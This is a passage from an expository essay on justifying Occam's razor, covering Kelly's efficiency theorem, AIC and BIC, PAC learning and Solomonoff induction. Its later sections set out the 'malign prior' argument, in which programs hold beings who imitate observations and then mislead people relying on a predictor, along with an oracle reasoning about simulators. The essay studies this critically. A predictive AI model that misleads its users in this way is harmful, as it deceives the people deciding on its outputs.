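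A sceptic who refuses to generalise does worse than the ornithologist. If all ravens are black, the sceptic never concludes that they are. But the ornithologist can't tell when she has reached the truth, because the next raven could always be white.

Convergence places almost no limits on what someone believes in the short run. Another ornithologist could insist that a white raven will turn up until she has seen a million black ones, and only then switch to "all ravens are black". Her method would converge too. Since a bias towards complexity does no permanent harm, we can't recommend simplicity just because a bias towards it does none either. Kelly compares recommending it on that ground to crediting a flat tyre with getting you to work because you can fix it.

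### A game against nature

Kelly's own answer concerns how directly a method reaches the truth. He imagines a device that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many there will be or when the last will appear. A scientist has to find the total. Her opponent, whom Kelly calls nature, decides when each particle appears and represents the worst case she could face.

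Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, generalise the particles to effects. An effect may take arbitrarily long to appear, but it stays on record once someone has observed it. In curve fitting, data that rule out every straight line are one effect, and data that rule out every quadratic curve are another. These effects can take a long time to appear because a very flat parabola looks like a straight line even in a fairly large sample.

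A theory's complexity is, roughly, the number of effects it predicts that have not appeared yet. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson define it exactly using chains of possible sets of effects, all compatible with the evidence so far. Each set in a chain contains the one before it and would make a different theory true. A set's complexity is the number of steps in the longest chain that leads to it, and a theory is as complex as the simplest set that would make it true. Complexity therefore changes with the evidence. For example, the theory that there are exactly two particles has complexity 2 before any particle has appeared and 0 after two have.

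Dropping an answer counts against the scientist as a retraction, but moving from no answer to an answer does not. In this game, Occam's razor is the rule that she should give an answer only if it is the single simplest theory compatible with the evidence, and otherwise suspend judgment. A companion rule, stalwartness, requires her to keep an answer for as long as it remains the simplest.

Suppose the total number of effects is zero, one or two. A scientist who follows both rules answers "zero" at the start, "one" after the first effect and "two" after the second, so she retracts an answer once for each effect.

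Another scientist answers "one" before any effect has appeared. If none appears, she must eventually switch to "zero", because the total might really be zero and her method would otherwise not converge to the truth. An effect could then appear, and she would have to return to "one". If a second effect appeared after that, she would have to switch again, to "two".

| Total number of effects | Following the razor | Retractions | Guessing "one" first | Most retractions nature can force |
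|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero | 0 | one, zero | 1 |
| 1 | zero, one | 1 | one, zero, one | 2 |
| 2 | zero, one, two | 2 | one, zero, one, two | 3 |

An adversary who controls when effects appear can force any convergent method to retract its answers. The adversary withholds all effects until the scientist answers "zero", then reveals one and waits for "one", and so on. With $n$ effects, this forces at least $n$ retractions. A scientist who follows Ockham's razor never makes more than $n$, while one who guesses ahead can be forced to make an extra retraction first.

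Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's efficiency theorem generalizes this. Among convergent methods that never give an answer the evidence has already refuted, the efficient ones are exactly those that always follow both rules. A method is efficient if, at every level of complexity, its worst case involves no more retractions than that of any convergent rival that has given the same answers so far. Any method that breaks either rule has, at some point, a rival whose worst case is better at every level. The theorem also assumes that each theory is true for only one set of effects, and that no chain of theories comes to a dead end while a longer chain exists elsewhere.

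A scientist who has guessed ahead of Ockham's razor will have to drop her premature answer either now or later, so counting retractions gives her no reason to return to the razor. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore prove a second theorem that also considers the timing of retractions. By that standard she should return at once, because she then holds the premature answer for less time.

### What the theorem guarantees

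Kelly compares the razor to a local resident who directs every lost driver to the same motorway entrance. The resident doesn't know where any of them live, but drivers who ignore her risk having to make a U-turn before they start for home. Her advice is useful even though it never changes, which answers the puzzle about the broken thermometer.

The guarantee covers only worst cases. If the effect appears immediately after the second scientist guesses "one", she retracts nothing, while the scientist who followed the razor retracts once. Following the razor can also leave someone in error for any length of time, because an effect that is still to come can take arbitrarily long to appear. The same is true of every convergent method.

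The theorem does not imply that the simplest theory compatible with the present evidence is probably true, because the argument assigns no probabilities to theories. So it gives no odds like the billion to one that a simplicity prior gave in favour of the diamond.

We can still apply it to the vault. Suppose that any screen in front of the camera will eventually rip. A vault with a screen can look like a vault with a diamond until the screen rips, but a vault with a diamond will never show a rip. This makes "diamond" the simpler answer, however many bits each model takes, and the most direct way to reach the truth is to start with "diamond" and switch if a rip appears. That is reasonable advice for someone who only needs the right answer eventually, but it may not help someone who wants to stop the thief before the screen rips.

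If the screen never rips and nothing else ever distinguishes the two models, no method converges to the truth whichever model is true, so the theorem does not apply. Fitzpatrick (2013) points out in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that the theorem therefore can't justify choosing between theories that agree on all possible data. Kelly accepts this, and thinks that in such a case the razor can lead us only to a theory that gets the observations right.

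Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show that a scientist cannot improve on the razor's worst case by acting at random, even though choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors has a better worst case than any fixed plan. If a random method converges, the probability that it gives the right answer approaches one. In the worst case, the first effect therefore appears only once the method is almost certain to answer "zero", and the second only once it is almost certain to answer "one". Random methods can also do worse than the razor. Suppose that a scientist tosses a coin at every stage to decide whether to give the simplest answer or suspend judgment. From the second toss onwards, there is a 1/4 chance each time that she drops an answer she held, so she averages one retraction every four tosses even if no effect ever appears.

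### Is efficiency enough?

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that people use theories to make predictions, which the theorem gives them no reason to trust. He imagines a rival to standard aerodynamics that agrees with it on every flight so far but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If engineers reject the rival because it is less simple, then simplicity has to give passengers a reason to expect their plane to stay up, and fewer retractions in the long run do not give them one.

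One reply is that nobody has a better justification. David Hume's problem of induction is that no finite set of observations guarantees anything about the next one, and attempts to show that observations at least make some predictions probable have met with similar objections. Fitzpatrick agrees that the problem is unsolved, but he doesn't think an account of science is adequate if it leaves us with no confidence in any prediction. Another reply is that a Bayesian could choose prior probabilities that lead to efficient convergence, and then use them as degrees of confidence. Fitzpatrick answers that those numbers would still be justified only by the long run. He seems right, because Kelly has shown that the razor is a good strategy for someone who will keep investigating, whereas passengers on tomorrow's flight need a reason to be confident in a prediction now.

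Some critics say that avoiding retractions is merely convenient and has little to do with knowledge. Kelly replies that we already value being able to verify a claim, which means being guaranteed to reach the truth with at most one change of mind, from "no" to "yes". He argues that if being one change away from the truth matters, then so does being two changes away, and so on. The first step is persuasive, but it's less clear that being ninety-nine changes away is much better than being a hundred away.

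Section 1 noted that changing the code can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter. Kelly's definition of complexity avoids this problem, as an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. Call an emerald "grue" if it is first observed before a certain date and is green, or first observed later and is blue. Every green emerald seen before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Suppose that either emeralds stay green forever or newly observed ones turn out blue from some date onwards. Someone who answers "green" until a blue one appears retracts at most once. Someone who bets on a change in 2050 may have to retract when new emeralds are still green after that date, and again when blue ones appear in 2070. People who spoke of grue instead of green would count the same retractions.

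However, the result depends on which possibilities we consider. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same analysis favours "grue" for some other sets of possibilities. A reader of the forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* raised a similar difficulty. Suppose a device has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If we know only that the total is finite, Kelly's razor gives us no reason to expect another particle in ten seconds. The post's writer replied that we could instead ask whether the device always emits on schedule or sometimes misses an emission. "Always" is then the simpler answer, because an unreliable device can look regular for a long time but a regular one never misses. This gives the intuitive result, but only with a suitable choice of question.

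In the notebook page *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, describes Kelly's justification of the razor as nearly the only one he knows that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make huge assumptions about the world. He finds some features of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but expects these problems to be solvable. The definition of complexity closely follows the way evidence can force retractions, so it's not surprising that the razor turns out to be efficient. The result is still interesting because the same definition gives the usual ranking of polynomials by degree and of causal theories by number of connections.

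### Truth and prediction in statistics

In the particle game, one observation can refute a theory. Statistical data are noisy, and a more flexible model always fits them at least as well as a simpler model that it contains as a special case. Statisticians therefore often score models by their fit and add a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Two common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

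$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat{L}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and $\hat{L}$ is the probability the model assigns to the data at its best-fitting parameter values. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score. AIC adds 2 to the score for each parameter, while BIC adds $\ln n$, which is more than 2 once there are at least eight observations.

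The two can disagree even about a coin. Suppose it lands heads 536 times in 1,000 tosses, and we compare two models of it. The first has no adjustable parameters, and its probability of heads is fixed at 0.5. The second has one adjustable parameter, the probability of heads, which we set to 0.536 to fit the data.

| Model | $-2\ln\hat{L}$ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1386.3 | 1386.3 | 1386.3 |
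| Adjustable coin | 1381.1 | 1383.1 | 1388.0 |

The adjustable model improves the fit by 5.2. This exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 but not BIC's penalty of 6.9, so AIC selects the adjustable model and BIC selects the fair coin.

AIC and BIC can select different models because they are designed for different purposes. BIC is consistent, meaning that, under its assumptions, if the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the data grow. AIC is designed for accurate prediction and is not consistent. If the coin is fair, AIC will still select the adjustable model about 16% of the time, however many tosses are made. For BIC, the figure is about 0.9% at 1,000 tosses and 0.02% at a million.

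If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.51, the fair-coin model is false, but it may still predict better than a model that estimates the probability from the data. With few tosses, the estimate is likely to be further from 0.51 than 0.5 is. The estimate's average squared error is about $1/(4n)$ after $n$ tosses, while the fair model's is always $0.01^2$, so the estimate is better on average after about 2,500 tosses. At about the same point, the average improvement in fit from estimating the probability, $1 + 0.0004n$, reaches AIC's penalty of 2. It doesn't reach BIC's penalty until about 22,500 tosses. Between about 2,500 and 22,500 tosses, BIC therefore tends to select the fair model, even though it is false and predicts worse.

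Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no method of selecting a model can avoid this conflict. AIC is minimax-rate optimal for estimating a regression function, which means that its worst-case error shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve, but a consistent method cannot have this property. The coin example suggests why. To stop choosing the adjustable model by mistake, a consistent method has to require more and more improvement in fit as the data grow, so it can miss a small real bias for too long. For a bias just too small for BIC to detect, the fair model's squared error is roughly $\ln n$ times that of the estimate. This ratio is about 7 at 1,000 tosses and 14 at a million, and it grows without limit.

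AIC and BIC can be partly combined. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes judging from the data whether one of the candidates is likely to be true or all of them are only approximations, then using BIC in the first case and AIC in the second. If that judgment is reliable, the predictions eventually become about as good as the best candidate's in either case. This is a weaker goal than minimax-rate optimality, so it doesn't conflict with Yang's theorem. When none of the candidates is true, a preference for few parameters can mislead even with unlimited data. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC almost certainly selects the smaller model in the long run, although the larger one predicts new data better.

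Good prediction may also be the wrong aim. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson mention a formula that accurately predicts cancer rates from the number of ashtrays. It would be of little use for predicting the effect of banning ashtrays, because ashtrays don't cause cancer. A true causal model would predict that effect correctly, even if it predicted today's cancer rates slightly less well.

### Few hypotheses or simple ones?

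Computer scientists have a different argument for simplicity, from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", and looks for a rule that will label new ones correctly. The theory concerns how many examples the learner needs before its rule will probably have a low error rate.

Take a rule that is wrong on more than 5% of cases. The probability that it nevertheless fits 500 independent examples perfectly is less than $0.95^{500}$, or about 7 in a trillion. If the learner considers only rules that it can write in at most 20 bits, there are fewer than $2^{21}$ of them, or about 2.1 million. So the probability that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most

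$$2^{21} \times 0.95^{500} \approx 0.000015,$$

or about 1 in 65,000. If the learner finds a short rule that fits everything, it therefore seems to have good reason to trust it. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published a theorem along these lines in 1987 under the title *Occam's Razor*.

But the calculation uses only the number of rules. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we pick 2.1 million rules that each take a million bits to write. If one of them fits all 500 examples, we can trust it just as much. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2020) proved a theorem very similar to the one from 1987. Read in the same way, it would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complex hypotheses. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi makes the same point with a sparse set of programs, most of them enormous.

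Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out essential parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm, and that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm is impossible once we restore them. But they defend these algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, and do not claim that the theorem epistemically justifies Occam's razor. So their reply may answer Herrmann's objection to the algorithms without showing that a shorter rule is more likely to be true.

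Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts that the theory doesn't favour simple individual hypotheses, but argues that it favours simple classes of hypotheses. He measures a class's simplicity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off and "no" to the rest has a VC dimension of 1, because it can label any single number either way but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". VC dimension differs from the number of parameters. The curves $\sin \alpha x$ have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because with a suitable $\alpha$ they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Unlike description length, VC dimension doesn't depend on the language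 in which we write the hypotheses.

A central theorem of the field is that a learner can have a guarantee of finding nearly the best hypothesis in a class, whatever process generates the examples, only if the VC dimension of the class is finite. The smaller the dimension, the stronger the guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants such guarantees has a reason to choose a simple class. This reasoning doesn't assume that the world is simple, but its conclusion is limited, because the best hypothesis in a simple class may still be bad. The error of the learner's choice $\hat{h}$ has two parts:

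$$L(\hat{h}) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h) + \Big[L(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h)\Big].$$

The first part is the error of the best hypothesis in the class $\mathcal{H}$. The second is how much worse the learner's choice is than that hypothesis, and only this second part comes with a guarantee. A smaller class makes the second part easier to control but often makes the first part larger.

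Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to rich collections of hypotheses, such as all polynomials. The learner divides the collection into a sequence of classes before seeing the data, for instance by degree, and gives each class a weight, with the weights adding up to at most one. It then chooses the hypothesis that minimises its error on the examples plus a penalty proportional to

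$$\sqrt{\frac{d_n - \log w_n - \log \delta}{m}},$$

where $d_n$ and $w_n$ are the VC dimension and weight of the hypothesis's class, $m$ is the number of examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Sterkenburg proves that a learner that simply picks the best fit can't have a comparable guarantee when the whole collection has infinite VC dimension. He has no proof that every method with such a guarantee must trade fit for simplicity, but he finds it hard to imagine one that doesn't.

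The simplicity prior appears here as a special case. If each class contains a single hypothesis with weight $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits, longer hypotheses receive larger penalties. The guarantee holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, including codes that give the shortest descriptions to bizarre hypotheses. A good code gives short descriptions to hypotheses that turn out to be accurate, but we can't tell from the mathematics in advance which code that will be.

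The philosopher John Norton takes this to show that appeals to simplicity are really appeals to background facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that the learner needs some such division and penalty to get the guarantee, even if the truth lies in a complex class. Both seem partly right. Sterkenburg explains why a learner should have a preference of this kind, but deciding which hypotheses should come first takes knowledge of the subject.

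The no-free-lunch theorems show why some such knowledge is necessary. Suppose a learner has seen all but three cases, and each of the remaining three could be "yes" or "no". There are eight ways to label them. Any set of three predictions gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last. If we count all eight labellings equally, every method averages 1.5 correct predictions, including one that always prefers the more complex pattern. More general versions of the theorem show that any learning algorithm fails in some situations where another would succeed.

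The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded that no general argument can show that simpler hypotheses are more accurate. Sterkenburg agrees that the theorems rule out a justification that works whatever the world is like. But they leave room for guarantees relative to a learner's assumptions, and he thinks we should want guarantees of this kind, because inquiry always starts from beliefs we already have. Neurath made a similar point when he compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Counting all eight labellings equally is also an assumption. It implies that the cases already seen carry no information about the rest, which hardly anyone believes about ravens or coins.

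All these guarantees concern how often a rule will be wrong on new cases from the same source as the examples. Kelly objects that people act on what they learn, and their actions can change the source. This is a serious problem in the vault, because searching for good-looking videos may turn up many staged ones even if the training examples contained almost none. A low error rate on the training examples therefore doesn't limit the error rate on the videos the search finds.

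## Does a prior over computer programs find the real world or only predict observations?

The guarantees in statistical learning theory hold relative to a set of hypotheses that someone chose in advance. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose set includes every process that a computer could simulate, with more weight given to those with shorter programs. If a computer could simulate the world, this set includes the right hypothesis. The method, known as Solomonoff induction, predicts extremely well in theory, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

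### Guessing programs at random

Imagine a general-purpose computer $U$ that reads its program one bit at a time, and suppose we choose each bit by tossing a fair coin. Most programs written this way do nothing useful. But any particular program of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, so there is some chance that the output will begin with any given string $x$ of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's prior probability for $x$ is that chance:

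$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and each $p$ in the sum ends at the last bit the computer had to read to complete $x$. To predict whether a 1 comes next, the learner divides $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$.

We can also write the prior as a weighted mixture of hypotheses (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). Each hypothesis $\mu$ is a rule that gives probabilities to observations. It starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts.

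Suppose the observations follow a fixed rule with no randomness, and its shortest program has 1,000 bits. The rule starts with at least $2^{-1000}$ of the total weight. Each time the learner guesses the likelier bit and is wrong, the observation refutes hypotheses that held at least half of the weight, so the true rule's share at least doubles. A share can't exceed one, which means that the learner can guess wrongly at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends. (Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 errors per bit.)

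Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers random processes too. Let $\mu$ be the computable process that generates the data, and let $e_t$ be the difference between the learner's probability and the true probability that bit number $t$ is a 0. In the form that Vitányi and Li give in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the theorem is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[e_t^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

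With $K(\mu) = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side is about 347, which is the most total squared error the learner can expect over an endless sequence. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the learner can expect to be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times.

The proof starts from the fact that $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string, because $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. If we score a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the learner's total score is therefore never worse than that of $\mu$ by more than $K(\mu)\ln 2$. An error of $e$ in a probability worsens the expected score by at least $2e^2$. Dividing by two gives the bound. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* has a total twice as large, because it adds up the errors for both possible bits.)

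The bound limits the total error, but not when it occurs. A learner could predict years of footage almost perfectly and still be badly wrong one morning.

### The same guarantee for a true model and a false one

$K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that gives the right probabilities for the observations, and that program need not work the way the world does.

If the diamond model is 100 bits long, the screen model is 130 bits long, and the screen never rips, both models give the same probability to every possible video. When the diamond is on its pedestal, the learner's total squared error is at most about 35. When the diamond is gone, the 130-bit screen model would suggest a limit of about 45, but the limit is still 35 because the diamond model also gives the right probabilities for footage of a screen. The learner therefore has the same guarantee whether the model holding nearly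 all its weight is true or false.

Each entry in the mixture is only a set of probabilities for observations, so the two models, which assign the same probabilities, share one entry. If we list the programs separately, the odds between them stay at the $2^{30}$ to one set by their lengths.

### Finding the observer

A program for the laws of physics does not output what one camera sees. It outputs a universe, and something must then pick the camera's data out of it. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, treats this second job as part of the theory. He writes $q$ for a program that generates a universe and $s$ for a program that extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen, he selects the one with the smallest total

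$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

An extreme example shows why $s$ has to count. Suppose we write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one long row. A very short program can print this row, which contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe. But nobody can predict anything from the row without knowing where to look, and stating the position takes about as many bits as the recording itself. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing. Although $q$ is very short, $s$ is so long that together they are longer than the pair for ordinary physics.

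In ordinary cosmology, by contrast, Hutter estimates that locating a person takes only 111 bits: 75 to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among eight planets, and 33 for one human being among seven billion. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. So a vast universe in which we occupy an unremarkable place can still give the shortest account of what we see. But the 111 bits don't include the instructions for turning the state of a brain or a camera into a stream of data, and that part of $s$ could be much longer.

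The length of $s$ can decide between theories. Hutter's example compares the geocentric and heliocentric models using the astronomical tables available in 1600, which record the sky as seen from Earth. The geocentric model describes this view more or less directly, while the heliocentric model needs an extra calculation to convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both fitted the tables perfectly, a simplicity prior would favour the heliocentric model only if its laws were shorter by more bits than the conversion added.

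Suppose, with invented numbers, that the geocentric model takes 5,000 bits for $q$ and 200 for $s$, and the heliocentric model takes 3,000 and 900. The heliocentric model is then shorter, at 3,900 bits against 5,200. If the conversion raised the heliocentric model's $s$ to 2,500 bits, its total would be 5,500 and the geocentric model would be shorter. An astronomer on the Sun would not need the conversion, so two observers of the same planets could disagree about which model is simpler. Hutter adds that the real geocentric model was less accurate, and the bits it got wrong lengthen its total. He thinks this settles the matter in favour of the heliocentric model, which seems right, but then the result depends heavily on accuracy.

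Another of his examples is a short program that runs every possible program in turn, a few steps at a time, and so generates every computable universe. To predict our observations with it, we have to specify which of those universes is ours, which takes about as many bits as stating our physics directly. The theory that all computable universes exist is therefore only a fixed number of bits longer than the theory that only ours does. Both make the same predictions, so accuracy cannot decide between them. If the difference were 50 bits, a learner would put the odds against the other universes at $2^{50}$ to one and never have any reason to revise them. Hutter seems content with this. He regards the string of observations as the only thing given, and everything we build on it as "pure 'imagination'".

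Counting the bits needed to locate the observer can also make the prior more sensible. Suppose a universe contains many vault cameras whose footage has been identical so far. A million of them face diamonds and a thousand face screens. One program $q$ generates all of them, and picking out any one takes about 20 bits. The odds are then a thousand to one that the learner's camera faces a diamond, because a thousand times as many cameras do. The screen model no longer needs extra bits to specify a robber, since robbers follow from the laws and starting conditions like everything else. The prior now reflects how common such thefts really are, which is what we would want. But somebody with enough resources could change the odds by changing the number of cameras of each kind.

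### Programs with inhabitants

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that Solomonoff's prior may give a lot of weight to programs containing reasoning beings who imitate our observations to influence us. Writers on the subject call such a prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at more length.

The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years with no penalty beyond that for its length. Some rich universes need only very short programs. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, which programmers have written in anything from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output might take 16 bytes in total, with 10 to 1,000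 bytes as a reasonable range.

Suppose such life appears and does physics for a very long time. It might discover that its universe is a very short program. It might also reason that somewhere, people are using Solomonoff's prior, and that whatever happens at certain easily described places in its universe counts as the program's output. So it simulates other universes, looks for people who rely on the prior for important decisions, and uses those places to write exactly the data these people have seen. The program then predicts their data as well as the true laws do, so it keeps its weight. When the people face a decision that the beings in the program care about, the beings write a continuation that suits them.

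For this to matter, the rival program must be about as short as the honest one. The honest program for the vault contains the laws of our universe and instructions for reading one camera. Those instructions are long because the camera is a random-looking object from the point of view of physics. The rival contains the laws of another universe and instructions for reading a place that is easy to describe. The beings in that universe work out which observers to imitate, so the program need not specify them. They would also concentrate on people who matter to them. Xu suggests that they might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand, which would save 30 to 40 bits compared with spreading their effort evenly.

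If the rival program won, the learner would have a compact model that had predicted every frame of the footage. But the model would contain no pedestal or camera, only a message that somebody wrote in another universe.

Xu is right that a program needs no extra length to predict correctly at first and then mislead. Its text contains no instruction to mislead, because the beings arrive at that plan themselves as a consequence of simple laws. But this doesn't show that the program was short enough to compete in the first place.

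Michael Cohen raised a harder problem in the forum post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The beings can study how their universe works, but they never see the rule that turns some part of it into output. In his example, 80 instructions in the program could each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, which leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The beings cannot reduce that uncertainty, however intelligent they are. Christiano answered that the honest program faces the same difficulty, because very few of the ways to read data out of a universe read a particular camera on Earth. The beings can ignore every rule that nobody could exploit and prepare for many of the others at once. For instance, they could control the most energetic events in their universe or build enormous numbers of cameras, though they would never learn whether any of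 it had worked.

Christiano seems right that only the comparison matters. Even a method of sending messages that nearly always fails could beat a camera that was never designed to be easy to find. But his claim that the beings win by a huge margin rests on intuitions about which rules are short, and nobody has calculated their lengths.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so beings inside a program can at best simulate people who use a practical substitute. But the beings couldn't influence that substitute, because its designers would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it prints a bit is about as slow as a program can be. They could influence the exact prior, but couldn't work out what their influence would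 do. Also, if the simulated people run the program that contains the beings, the simulation always lags behind the original, so by the time the beings find the moment they want to influence, it is already in their own past.

A commenter replied that one can understand a process well enough to exploit it without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust her without reproducing the government. nostalgebraist accepted that this might be so but wanted someone to show it. In his view, pretending that the beings can compute the prior may be the kind of idealisation that gives a completely wrong answer, like leaving out the thin layer of air next to a wing's surface when calculating the flow around it. This objection most weakens the claim that the problem carries over to real learners, which all have limited time.

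### Could the strange hypothesis be correct?

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of Solomonoff induction, used to dismiss the argument for another reason. If the prior gives serious weight to our being in a simulation, perhaps we should too, in which case the learner isn't making a mistake. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he partly withdrew this. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is a physical thing inside it, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't include this assumption. It doesn't favour data from a sensor over data from the inside of a star, so a program that describes the real world needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The programs of beings who imitate only decision-makers don't need most of those bits, so the learner may give these programs more weight than we would.

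Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, that is similar to the count of cameras. Suppose a civilisation with the same laws of physics as ours runs a trillion simulations of our planet. Each simulation's address is about as long as the original's, so each gets about the same weight, and together they outweigh the original by a trillion to one. The comparison also depends on such civilisations being fairly common, because otherwise the extra length needed to describe one would cancel the advantage.

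Wyeth says that for the prior to be malign, the simulating universe must also have a short description, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care very much about influencing universes they will never visit. Their programs also lose weight each time they assign a high probability to an intervention that then doesn't happen. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

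The error bound gives some protection, because a program is ruled out once one of its predictions proves false. If the shortest program for the true process has 1,000 bits and no randomness, the learner can't guess wrongly more than 1,000 times, whichever programs cause the errors. But one error at the right moment may be enough. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant found such bounds reassuring. Another answered that a program with goals could predict correctly for any length of time before misleading people, or could mislead them only about actions they would then not take. For example, it could falsely predict that a certain plan will lose the diamond. People would reject the plan, so no footage would ever show that the prediction was wrong.

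Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that this argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly tries to predict whether a president will later approve of having gone to war with some aliens. By any normal calculation the answer is yes. Then the oracle wonders whether it is more likely to be in a simulation than in the original world, and what the people running the simulation would make happen. This version avoids the arguments about program length, but it depends more heavily on how a reasoner should count its possible copies, a question philosophers disagree about.

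### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on the computer $U$, or equivalently on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. If an interpreter of $c$ bits allows computer $U$ to run programs written for computer $V$, then

$$K_U(\mu) \le K_V(\mu) + c$$

for every $\mu$, with the same $c$ throughout. Changing the language therefore adds at most $c\,(\ln 2)/2$ to the bound on squared error, which is another 347 for an interpreter of 1,000 bits. Over an endless sequence this hardly matters, and Leike notes that the learner succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

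The choice of language matters a great deal when two models always make the same predictions. If each language has a 40-bit interpreter for the other, switching languages could lengthen the diamond model from 100 bits to 140 and shorten the screen model from 130 to 90. The odds would change from $2^{30}$ to one for the diamond model to $2^{50}$ to one for the screen model, and no footage would ever change them back. Sterkenburg points out that if we choose two machines after fixing a string, the difference between the string's description lengths on those machines can be anything.

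Defenders of the prior usually answer that learners with different languages come to agree as the data accumulate. The philosopher Sven Neth accepts this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), but points out that no computer can calculate the prior. The usual remedy is a computable approximation, but different approximations don't always come to agree. A defender who uses one therefore loses the guarantee of convergence that was supposed to make the choice of language harmless. Even the exact priors converge only with probability one, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge.

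By 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the underlying obstacle: any predictor that a computer can run fails completely on some sequence that a computer can generate. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down whichever bit it rates less likely, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, however long the sequence runs. The program that generates the sequence is hardly longer than the predictor's own. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. A computer can calculate better and better estimates of the prior's predictions, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are.

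Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. The convergence theorem only needs each computable process to have some weight $w$ above zero, which gives a bound of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$. Short programs don't need larger weights. The weights do force a kind of preference for simplicity in the very long run, because they must add up to at most one. All but finitely many hypotheses must therefore have tiny weights, and only finitely many are short in any language. But we can still put the first billion hypotheses in any order.

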